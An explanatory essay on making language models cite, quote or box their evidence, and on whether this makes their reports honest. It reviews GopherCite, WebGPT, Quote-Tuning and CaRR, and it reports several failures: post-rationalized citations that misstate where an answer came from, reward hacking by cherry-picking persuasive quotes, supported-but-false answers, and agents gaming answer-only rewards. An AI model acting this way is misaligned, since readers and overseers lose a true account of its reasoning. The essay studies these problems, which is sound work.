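# Requiring AI models to show where their evidence is, and whether it makes their reports honest

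## What it means to make a model show its evidence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Such programs answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the document or image at hand. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and the wording rarely distinguishes them from correct answers. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues observed in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) that, by default, users must either accept a model's claims blindly or verify them on their own.

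One remedy is to require the model to show the support for each claim by attaching a link, a passage number, a verbatim quotation, or a box drawn on an image. The research literature has no settled name for these attachments. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers, nearly all of them about text, and found that different papers used "citation", "attribution" or "quotation" for closely related work. "Evidence pointer" is a convenient term for all these attachments.

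Suppose someone gives a model three numbered passages from a town council's records and asks when a footbridge reopened. The model answers, "The Aldmoor footbridge reopened in May 2019 (passage 2)." Passage 2 contains the sentence "After fourteen months of repairs, the footbridge reopened to the public on 6 May 2019." The pointer is the passage number, and the passage supports the claim because a reader could establish the claim from it alone.

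Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a kitchen. The model writes "A red kettle stands on the stove" and adds four numbers: 412, 180, 530, 335. These are the pixel positions of a rectangle's left, top, right and bottom edges, and software can draw the rectangle over the photograph. Linking words to the part of an image they describe is called visual grounding. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, compare it to finding the span of a text that answers a question, with the added difficulty of matching words to pixels. The match between evidence and claim is also a little looser for images. A tight box around the kettle shows that it is a red kettle, but it may cut off the stove and so not show where the kettle stands.

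### Where an answer comes from

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its weights or parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Those numbers end up storing a lot of factual knowledge, called parametric memory, which lets the model name the capital of Germany without consulting a document.

A model can also work from text in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input before the model starts to write. RAG does not produce citations on its own, and Schreieder and colleagues point out that designers have to add a mechanism for them. Other systems write the answer first and then search for sources. In others, the user pastes in a document.

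A model can still use its memory when the passages are in its input. The model that answered the question about the footbridge may also have seen the reopening date in training, and its answer doesn't show which it used. Models that describe pictures can take a similar shortcut. Kettles often stand on stoves, so a model describing a kitchen is likely to write "a kettle stands on the stove" whatever the picture shows. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research that traces hallucinations about images to this reliance on patterns in language, which grows as the model writes more and depends less on the picture.

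### Four properties that can come apart

When a model points to evidence for a claim, readers may assume that the claim is true, that the evidence supports it, that the model relied on the evidence, and that a person can check all this quickly. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even when the other three are right.

If the council's clerk mistyped the year and the footbridge in fact reopened in May 2018, the model's claim is false, even though the model took its date from the passage, the passage supports the claim, and a reader can confirm the match in ten seconds. The error is in the source, so citing it more carefully would not have helped.

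Support can fail on its own. Suppose passage 2 contains only the sentence "Engineers expect to finish the repairs and reopen the footbridge in May 2019," and the model concludes from it that the footbridge reopened in May 2019. The claim happens to be true, because the engineers kept to their schedule, and it came from the passage, which is one line long. But the passage doesn't support the claim, because it only reports what the engineers expected.

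The hardest failure to see is one of reliance, where a model cites a document it did not use to reach its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's night life. A model that takes its answer from the first document will cite that document. A model that already knows the answer can look for a document that agrees with it, which the paper calls post-rationalization, and produce exactly the same output. A reader can catch the mistake if the model cites the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it, but if the model cites the first document, the reader cannot tell from the output whether the model relied on it.

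Finally, the pointer may lead to the right evidence but leave it hard for the reader to check. A citation to a 400-page engineering report that gives the reopening date somewhere inside is correct but nearly useless. Checking the evidence can also require expertise. A box around a faint shadow on a chest X-ray may be perfectly placed, but only a radiologist can judge what the shadow shows.

Wallat and colleagues combine support and reliance in their definition of a faithful citation. The model must have retrieved the cited document, and the document must support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. The claim doesn't have to be true or easy to check. The definition has two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the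 answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Changing the evidence and rerunning the model like this is a counterfactual test.

Wallat and colleagues also hold that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. Applied strictly, this would remove a citation to a document that plainly states that Berlin is the capital, leaving a reader who only wanted to confirm the fact worse off. Whether the citation should stay depends on whether the reader is checking the claim or the model.

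### Corroborative and contributive attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names two kinds of attribution that a reader might want. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a claim, and contributive attribution identifies sources that led the model to make it.

They treat corroboration as a function of a claim and a source that equals 1 if the source corroborates the claim and 0 if it does not. "Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, that the claim is a fair paraphrase of the source, or that the claim follows logically from it. In the last case, the judgment is made by a person or an entailment checker (a model that judges whether one text implies another). The function doesn't depend on who wrote the claim, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence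 if a different model or a person had written it.

Whether a source contributed to an answer depends on the model and on what it would have answered without that source. Worledge and colleagues first define contribution for documents in the training data, by asking what the model would have answered had its developers trained it without the document. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without the document would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim no longer follows from the new answer, so the document counts as contributive. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed, so the document does not count. The same idea applies to text in the prompt, where the comparison is with a prompt that lacks the source. Testing this takes far less computation than retraining.

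*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) shows why the distinction between corroborating and contributing sources matters for supplied text. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, a search for corroborating sources may find nothing, because the text doesn't support the statement. A search for contributing sources should find the misread passage, which is what someone trying to correct the error needs. If the model answered from memory, the search for contributing sources should return no passage. A faithful citation has to point to a passage that both supports the statement and contributed to it.

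It is harder to say whether a model relied on a passage when the model's weights already contain the same fact. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, its answer stays the same when the passage is removed, so a method based on removal gives the passage a score near zero, as it would an irrelevant passage. Trinh and colleagues distinguish whether this particular text changed the output from whether the knowledge it carries did, since "contribute" can mean either. In the second sense, the passage deserves a high score even though the model could have answered without it. "The model relied on this passage" is therefore ambiguous, and anyone testing for reliance has to choose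 which meaning to test.

### Why a pointer might make reports more honest

One argument for the requirement is that a specific citation can be refuted. If a model says only that the footbridge reopened in May 2019, a reader who doubts it has to look for contrary evidence wherever it might exist. Once the model has cited passage 2, the reader can check that passage, and if it doesn't support the claim, that counts against the claim.

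A similar idea underlies research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes an image version in which the debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. They talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the image, and each may reveal only one pixel per game. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) restates the underlying hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides play as well as possible. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to look for flaws, but ordinary readers have no such opponent. A pointer to evidence can't help refute a false claim unless someone follows it, and even then the reader sees only the evidence that the model presented.

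Pointers also make claims easier to check, which matters as much for training a model as for reading its reports. In *WebGPT*, a project that trained a model to search the web and cite what it found, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued that judging whether an arbitrary claim is true is very hard, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. It is much easier to judge how well a given set of sources supports a claim. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, and human judges then agree with one another more often.

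Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach a model to meet a requirement such as showing its evidence. The model produces an answer, a scoring process gives the answer a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more probable. Because people cannot score every answer, developers often ask them to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations, this way. Their raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

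The reward can reflect only what the raters notice. If it is easier to find a convincing quotation than a representative one, training will favour the convincing one, and the model will score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is known as reward hacking. Nakano and colleagues thought their own procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find persuasive. So the argument from easy checking assumes that the sources are sound, that the model has chosen them fairly, and that people actually check them. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead to over-reliance, where people accept wrong answers.

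Another argument for the requirement is that it may lead a model to decline to answer when it finds no support. This works only if the model is rewarded more for declining than for bluffing. If any answer with a citation earns a reward and "I don't know" earns nothing, the model scores better by citing a source that doesn't fully support its answer. The system must also be able to distinguish weak support from strong, and the material it searches must be reasonably complete. Otherwise the requirement suppresses true claims that the material doesn't include.

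### Honesty and truth

A report can be honest without being accurate, or the reverse. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as honest if it believes everything it states, undeluded if everything it believes is true, and truthful if everything it states is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods in good faith. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It defines a lie as a statement that departs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it, so a model with excellent knowledge can still lie.

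All this assumes that a model has beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoid the question of whether it does by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes read from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, but where they cannot, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues worry that if training rewards both honesty and stating a convenient falsehood, a system could do both by believing the falsehood. For reasons like this, they prefer standards that judge whether statements are true, not whether the system believes them.

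A pointer connects a claim to a passage in a source, and whether that passage is true is a separate matter. The pointer's connection to honesty is even less direct. Fully honest reporting includes saying why one believes a claim, and a citation implies that the answer came from the cited source. In the post-rationalized Berlin case, the sentence is true and the document supports it, but the answer did not come from that document. Checking for support cannot reveal this because, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge argue in *Cited but Unused* (2026), a citation selected after the answer agrees with it by construction.

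Abbas and colleagues also say that such a passage lacks "confirmatory power". That seems too strong. The council's record confirms the date of the reopening no matter when the model found it. But the reader does lose information about whether the model's next answer will also rest on the documents, and whether the model would have mentioned a passage that contradicted its answer.

A model can give a false account of where its answer came from without lying. Under the definition that Ren and colleagues use, lying would require the model to have a belief about the answer's origin, and it may have none. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. We might say that the company lied although the spokesperson did not. A system in which one component fetches the passages, another writes the answer and a third attaches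 the citations could mislead a reader in much the same way, even if no component states anything it does not believe.

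## Choosing what the model must point to and when

Anyone who requires a model to point to its evidence must decide how precise the pointers should be and whether the model should find the evidence before, during or after writing the answer. Precision determines how much of the checking can be automated. Timing affects whether the evidence had any part in producing the answer.

### From a link to a quotation

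Suppose the model that reported the footbridge's reopening cites only the council's website. Software can confirm that the link opens, and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a program that extracts each citation from a long report along with the claim beside it. A person still has to find the sentence about the footbridge, decide whether it supports the date and judge whether the council's records are reliable.

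When the model cites a passage by number, the reader has less text to search. Software can confirm that the model received that passage, which rules out an invented source, and can display it next to the claim. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim still requires judgment, even if an entailment checker is used.

If the model must quote, software can find wrong quotations by searching the source for the exact words, and nobody has to interpret the text. GopherCite's format allows this check because it pairs each answer with a quotation from a named document. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, instead returns the position of the cited characters in the source document, so software can copy the text from there.

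According to *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), a reader checking a quotation only has to confirm that it keeps its original meaning in context, while a reader checking a paraphrase must also compare its wording with the source. If the answer draws a further conclusion from the quotation, the reader has to check that too.

### Linking values to cells

Pointers to numbers can be even more precise. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method for writing text from structured data such as the statistics of a basketball game. The model writes the name of a data field, such as the one for a team's score, instead of the value itself. A separate program then fills in the value, and readers can hover over a number in the finished text to see which cell it came from.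 The model can also write a formula, for example to add the scores of the first two quarters.

With most pointers, the model writes the claim and the pointer separately, so the two can disagree. In SymGen, the model writes a pointer in place of a value, and a program replaces it with the contents of the cell it points to. The printed number therefore comes from the cell, even if the model learned a different number in training. This guarantees reliance on the evidence only for the values the program fills in.

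The model can still choose the wrong cell. If two players each scored 12 points, a sentence about one may be correct while its link leads to the other's score. Three of the researchers checked the links in summaries of 20 games and found that over 99% were correct for each of the two models they tested. A simple program that matched numbers in the text to cells with the same value was right only 35% to 46% of the time. The same small numbers recur in the statistics, so the value alone often cannot identify the cell. Even when a link is correct, the words around the number can be false. A link to "30" does not show that the player dominated the game.

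The researchers then asked 60 people to look for errors in game summaries, some of which contained a slightly altered number. With the links, people decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at spotting errors.

### Quoting or paraphrasing

Quotations are easy to check but often make poor answers. Worledge and colleagues measured this trade-off on 480 questions, using GPT-4 to write answers in several styles from the same source quotations. "Quoted" answers joined the quotations with a few connecting words, while "paraphrased" answers reworded them without leaving anything out. "Entailed" answers could omit information and draw conclusions that followed from the quotations, and "abstractive" answers could also add unsourced information. Another system wrote its answer without sources and looked for citations afterwards.

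Thirty-one paid annotators found the freer styles more useful. Among the four styles, the largest gain came when the model could condense the sources and draw conclusions. Citations fully supported about 90% of sentences in quoted answers, 89% in paraphrased ones, 85% in entailed ones and 76% in abstractive ones, compared with 43% in answers from the system that added citations afterwards. Letting the model draw conclusions therefore lowered support by only a few percentage points, and most of the loss came from adding unsourced material or finding sources late.

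Checking time rose much sooner. Just rewording the quotations made sentences take over 40% longer to check, and sentences from the system that added citations after writing took about three times as long as quoted ones. Newer models may paraphrase more accurately than these older ones, but a careful reader still has to compare each paraphrase with its source.

One question in the study asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four quotations about the films and their directors but never answered the question. The entailed answer began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British. About half of the less useful quoted answers to questions like this gave the premises without the conclusion.

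A "verification-centric" report would accept some of this awkwardness. It would consist mainly of exact excerpts, each with its author, date and a link to the passage, with a short summary line above. Software would check that the excerpts match their sources, and for important questions a stronger model would look for more evidence on either side. The aim is for every claim to have a person responsible for it.

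Answering with excerpts works best when someone has already stated the fact plainly and at the right level for the reader. But people mostly ask models to explain, summarize or reason, and often no suitable excerpt exists. Under the proposal, the model can handle such requests by collecting excerpts first, writing its synthesis and then checking it against the originals, which stay visible beside it. The reader can then check the premises easily, but still has to judge the reasoning that connects them, which in these cases is most of what the reader asked for.

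Copyright can also limit quotation. A rule in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for its chatbot, prohibits reproducing "passages from books and articles, in whole or in part". Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noted that the rule was new in this version. The rule sets no word limit, and when Willison questioned the chatbot, it listed web search and citation guidelines among the instructions that Anthropic had not published. It is therefore unclear how the rule applies to a short quotation offered as evidence.

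### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can add citations as it writes, choosing each one based on the text so far, or the system can finish a draft and add citations in a second pass. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. ALCE contains general questions with short source texts, LongBench-Cite contains general questions with long ones, REASONS concerns citations in scientific papers, and FEVER consists of factual claims to verify.

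The "correctness" score combines precision (P), the share of the model's citations that were right, with recall (R), the share of the right citations that the model gave. It is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. "Coverage" is the proportion of the right citations that appear in the response. The table compares the versions that used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a search step.

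| Dataset | Coverage, during / after | Correctness, during / after | Seconds, during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34% / 62% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | 58% / 78% | 0.17 / 0.09 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS | 80% / 81% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| FEVER | 70% / 75% | 0.77 / 0.67 | 3.0 / 2.8 |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three of them, and it usually took longer. More elaborate methods changed the balance between coverage and correctness. On FEVER, a method that reasoned step by step and cited while writing reached a correctness of 0.94 but a coverage of only 27%, while a method that searched for and checked citations afterwards reached 0.77 and 74%. On ALCE, the step-by-step method took 17 seconds and the other took 6.

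Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing the answer for most high-stakes uses, and while writing it where precision matters most. Their results are a weak basis for that advice. They define recall and coverage in almost the same way, yet on FEVER the step-by-step method scored 88% on one and 27% on the other, so the two must measure different things. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards without any search scored 0.88 for correctness, more than twice the score of any method that searched. They don't explain this result, though they conclude that searching for sources matters most for citation quality.

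These scores also cannot detect post-rationalization, because they only compare the model's citations with a list of correct ones.

### Why the order matters for honesty

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a typical way to add citations after a model has written an answer. Software splits the answer and the documents into sentences, and a search tool finds the document sentences most similar to those in the answer. If the answer is wrong, the search still returns the most similar sentences, even if they contradict it. For example, it could match the false claim that the footbridge reopened in May 2019 to "The footbridge did not reopen in May 2019", because the two share nearly all their words.

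A later check may catch the mismatch, but if the checker wrongly approves it, the error remains with a citation attached (*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, 2026). Worledge and colleagues examined 34 faulty citations from the system that added citations after writing, and found that about two-thirds led to text that shared keywords with the claim but did not support it.

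The system can instead select its evidence first and write only from that selection. In the same study, 95% to 100% of the citations in answers written this way supported at least part of their sentence. Selecting evidence first also gives the model a chance to detect that evidence is missing before it writes an answer. When the researchers had to search for sources, the evidence-first systems declined to answer 44 of 300 questions, mostly because the search had found nothing adequate, while the system that wrote first declined only 4. When the researchers supplied suitable sources, the evidence-first systems declined none of another 300 questions.

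Requiring a model to select evidence before it answers doesn't rule out post-rationalization, because a model that already has an answer can select passages to fit it. The model also processes the question and all the documents before it writes anything, so it may not have arrived at the evidence and the answer in the order it writes them.

A model that cites while writing may also not have relied on the sources it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation, by replacing parts of the model's internal activity and observing the effect, and found that many components contributed. The paper argues that citations can create an "illusion of verifiability" when the answer does not rest on the source, though it did not trace the components that produced the answer. Requiring the model to give evidence before it answers makes it more likely that the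 model relied on that evidence, but only a separate test can show whether it did.

### Claims that no single passage supports

For some claims, there is no evidence to point to. If a model reports that the council's records contain no safety inspection of the footbridge, it has no passage to quote. It can state which records it searched and which terms it used. Without those details, the reader can't tell whether the records contain no inspection or the search missed it. With them, software can repeat the search, but a person still has to judge whether the records are complete and whether an inspection might appear under another name. Images raise a similar problem when a finding, such as a faint haze across both lungs, is too diffuse to mark with a box.

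Other claims need several sources together. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a claim that Z is X's maternal grandfather, which needs one source naming Y as X's mother and another naming Z as Y's father. A program that tests sources one at a time will find that neither supports the claim on its own. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 20 passages have more than a million combinations. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting the claim into smaller ones and finding a source for each, although here both smaller claims involve Y, whom the answer may never mention.

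Claims about a whole body of evidence are harder to support. Three quotations about late repairs can't show that most of the council's projects ran late. To show that, the model would have to list every project with a pointer to its dates and explain how it counted them.

A model can also reach the right answer from several sources but cite only some of them. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this citation failure. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model gives that date but cites only the second document, the answer is correct but the reader lacks the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital. If the model instead answers "1960", better citations can't help, because none of the documents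 support that answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each, and recorded how many of the necessary documents the models cited when they answered correctly. GPT-5.2, the best of them, always cited the necessary document when one was enough, but cited 87% of the necessary documents when the answer depended on a chain of two to four facts. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, cited 98% or more when one document was enough but only 49% for chains. Models most often cited the document that contained the answer and left out those that led to it.

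They expect the model to cite the document about Kinshasa even if it could have named the capital from memory, because the reader may not know it. This conflicts with Wallat and colleagues' view that a model answering from memory should not cite a document it did not use. A system could satisfy both rules by citing the document and labelling it as supporting evidence that the model did not use, if the system could detect which documents the model had used.

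| Type of claim | Suitable pointer | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that a source states directly | Verbatim quotation with its location | Context and reliability of the source |
| A number from a table | Link to the cell, with software filling in the value | Whether it is the right cell, and the words around the number |
| A simplified explanation | Paraphrase with the original passage beside it | Whether the paraphrase keeps the meaning |
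| A conclusion from several facts | A pointer for each fact, with the reasoning written out | Whether the conclusion follows |
| A general pattern across many documents | A list of all the cases, with a pointer for each | Whether the list is complete and the counting fair |
| An absence of evidence | The documents searched and the search terms | Whether the search would have found it |

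## Training a model to back its answers with quotes

Showing a model a few examples of quoted answers is not enough to make it quote well. GopherCite was built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. When its developers gave Gopher only a few examples, human raters accepted 21% of its quoted answers to open-ended questions. After training, the raters accepted 67%. Newer models overtook Gopher long ago, but the study is still useful because Menick and colleagues documented each stage of the training and tested whether the quoted answers were true.

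### How GopherCite learned to quote

GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search and put text from the results into the model's input. The model then wrote a single string with a claim, a document's title and a quotation from that document, each in a different kind of bracket so software could separate them. For a question about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation was a sentence listing the show's characters, including the dog.

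A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the parts matters. The probability of the whole string is

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The model writes an answer based on the question and the documents, then picks a quotation based on the question, the documents and the answer. This order let the researchers score an answer without its evidence, or supply a claim and have the model find a quotation for it. It also meant that the model could pick a quotation to justify an answer it had given for other reasons. Menick and colleagues state that they did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the model's reason for its answer.

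GopherCite's quotations were always exact. A model normally chooses each word or word fragment from its entire vocabulary, but while GopherCite was writing a quotation, software allowed only choices that continued an exact passage from the document. Without this constraint, the model misquoted about a quarter of the time, even after its first round of training.

That first round needed examples, and no good collection existed, so the researchers had Gopher write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Paid raters picked out the good ones, which left about 5,000 for training. The raters marked an answer as supported only if the quote convinced them that the whole answer was true. A supported answer was not always a plausible reply to the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on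 the outside, and quoted a page containing that sentence. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it didn't explain why.

Raters also chose the better of two answers to the same question. The researchers used about 33,000 of these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones raters would choose. The reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document, so that it would score answers from the same material a human user would have. Neither the model nor the user could detect if the document's next sentence contradicted the quotation.

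The researchers used this score in two ways. In reranking, GopherCite wrote up to 64 answers and showed the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score served as the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions came from real Google searches, and the open-ended ones from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five".

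| Method | Short questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on good examples, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Training on good examples, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (open-ended) | 75% | 67% |
| Answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5% | – |

Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning did. On short questions, combining the two did no better than reranking alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so reranking has less variety to choose from. Each test used only about 120 questions, so the gap between GopherCite's 80% and the 83.5% for humans is well within the margin of error.

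GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When the threshold made it decline 30% of questions, raters accepted over 90% of the short answers it gave and over 80% of the open-ended ones. The 90% is higher than the human score, but the humans had to answer every question.

### Supported answers that were false

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. It scores whether answers are true and whether they are informative, because a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

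Raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers to these questions plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues then had raters judge the same answers without the quotations, using the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. Only 22% were both truthful and informative, compared with 21% for the original Gopher, which quoted nothing. GopherCite's answers were truthful less often than Gopher's (22% against 31%), partly because GopherCite almost always gave a definite answer, while Gopher was more often evasive.

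GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a description of the company's slogan. It also answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters marked both answers as supported. Their instructions were to reject any answer they knew to be false, but their training had not covered slogans and fiction, and their comments suggest they saw the problem.

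Menick and colleagues also explain that hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote has nothing to quote for the true answer but can easily find a quotation for the false one. The system can do better when people have written about a misconception. For example, GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, quoting an article that debunks the claim that they use only 10%.

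TruthfulQA focuses on such traps, so these scores are weak evidence of how often GopherCite was wrong on ordinary questions. But they show that training a model to satisfy raters that its answers are supported can leave it no more truthful than before.

### Gathering quotations before answering

The system in *WebGPT*, which OpenAI built in 2021 from GPT-3, worked in the opposite order, collecting quotes first. It browsed the web by issuing text commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. The quote command saved an extract only if its words appeared on the current page. After browsing, the model received the question and its saved quotes and wrote an answer from them.

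The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that got the highest score from the reward model. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. With citations removed, other raters preferred its answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

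On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than any version of GPT-3 the researchers tested. They attribute this to the search engine's filtering and to their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources. GopherCite's designers took no special steps against unreliable sources. WebGPT could search the web and GPT-3 could not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from quoting and how much from searching. WebGPT also sometimes quoted poor sources. When asked whether a wish would come true, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

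### Quoting from memory

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to quote without fetching any documents. Language models memorize parts of their training text, and the paper's method, Quote-Tuning, rewards them for reproducing Wikipedia's wording in their answers.

Software measures this by looking up every run of 25 consecutive characters from an answer in a compact index of Wikipedia's text. The score is the percentage of runs found. The index is a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses text it contains but occasionally reports a match by mistake. For each of 20,000 questions, the researchers had the model write several answers and looked for two of similar length with clearly different scores. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, without having a human judge any of the answers.

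Llama 2 7B, a small open model, improved its score from 35% to 55% on questions like those used in training. When asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James, with four, but said in the same sentence that Bill Russell had five. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, and much of its wording matched Wikipedia.

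A match of twenty-five characters, or about five words, shows only that the words appear somewhere in Wikipedia. The software does not identify the article or check whether it supports the claim. The false sentence "LeBron James won the award a record six times" would earn credit for its last seven words, which Wikipedia uses about Abdul-Jabbar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

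Even so, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The model gave slightly fewer informative answers, so greater caution alone cannot explain the gain. It also lost up to 1.6 points on four tests of general ability. The researchers credit Wikipedia's reliability for the improved truthfulness. That is plausible, but an encyclopedia also describes slogans and novels, so a reliable source does not prevent every error like the Red Bull one. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

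### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Newer systems search the web over many steps to answer questions that no single page answers. Developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A system can earn that reward by guessing, or by following one clue and ignoring the rest. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for the evidence, called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR).

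Suppose the question is "What town was the birthplace of the engineer who designed the footbridge that reopened in May 2019?" Before training, a language model splits the question into simple statements with blanks for the unknown names: the bridge reopened in May 2019, the engineer designed the bridge, and the engineer was born in the town. When an agent submits an answer, a second language model, the judge, checks whether the response names the bridge, the engineer and the town. A statement can earn credit only if the agent has filled in all its blanks.

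Software then collects the text the agent saw on the pages it cites. Only 20 pages are allowed, so the agent can't gain by citing everything. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each completed statement. Finally, software checks that each supported statement connects to the final answer through names it shares with other supported statements.

If the cited pages support the reopening date and the engineer's birthplace, but not the claim that this engineer designed this bridge, only the statement about the birthplace counts. It includes the answer, while the statement about the reopening is not connected to the answer because no supported statement links the bridge to the engineer. The evidence reward is the share of statements that pass every check, which here is one in three.

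A wrong answer scores 0, regardless of its evidence. A correct answer scores 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for good evidence. To calculate this bonus, the method divides the attempt's evidence reward by the highest evidence reward among eight attempts at the same question, then multiplies the result by 0.3. If the best attempt supported all three statements, the agent with the broken chain would score 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. Training then reinforces the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

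The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult search questions. The token limit is the most text an agent could handle per question, and training used the lower limit.

| Agent | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarding the answer only | Rewarding the answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| 4 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 30% | 29% | 37% |
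| 30 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 29% | 36% | 38% |
| 30 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 38% | 37% | 43% |

Agents rewarded only for their answers did better than before at the limit used in training, but slightly worse at the higher limit. Zhang and colleagues found that these agents had learned to work from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. On questions that all the larger agents could finish, the one rewarded only for its answers cited 3.5 pages on average, down from 3.8 before reinforcement learning, while the one trained with CaRR cited 4.3. Still, only about half of the statements were both supported by the CaRR agent's citations and linked to its answer.

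Accuracy depended heavily on the details of the reward. When the researchers stopped checking whether the statements were connected, the small agent's accuracy at the higher limit fell from 37% to 32%, because the agent learned to find facts that satisfied individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. When they also rewarded evidence for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 27%, below its level before reinforcement learning.

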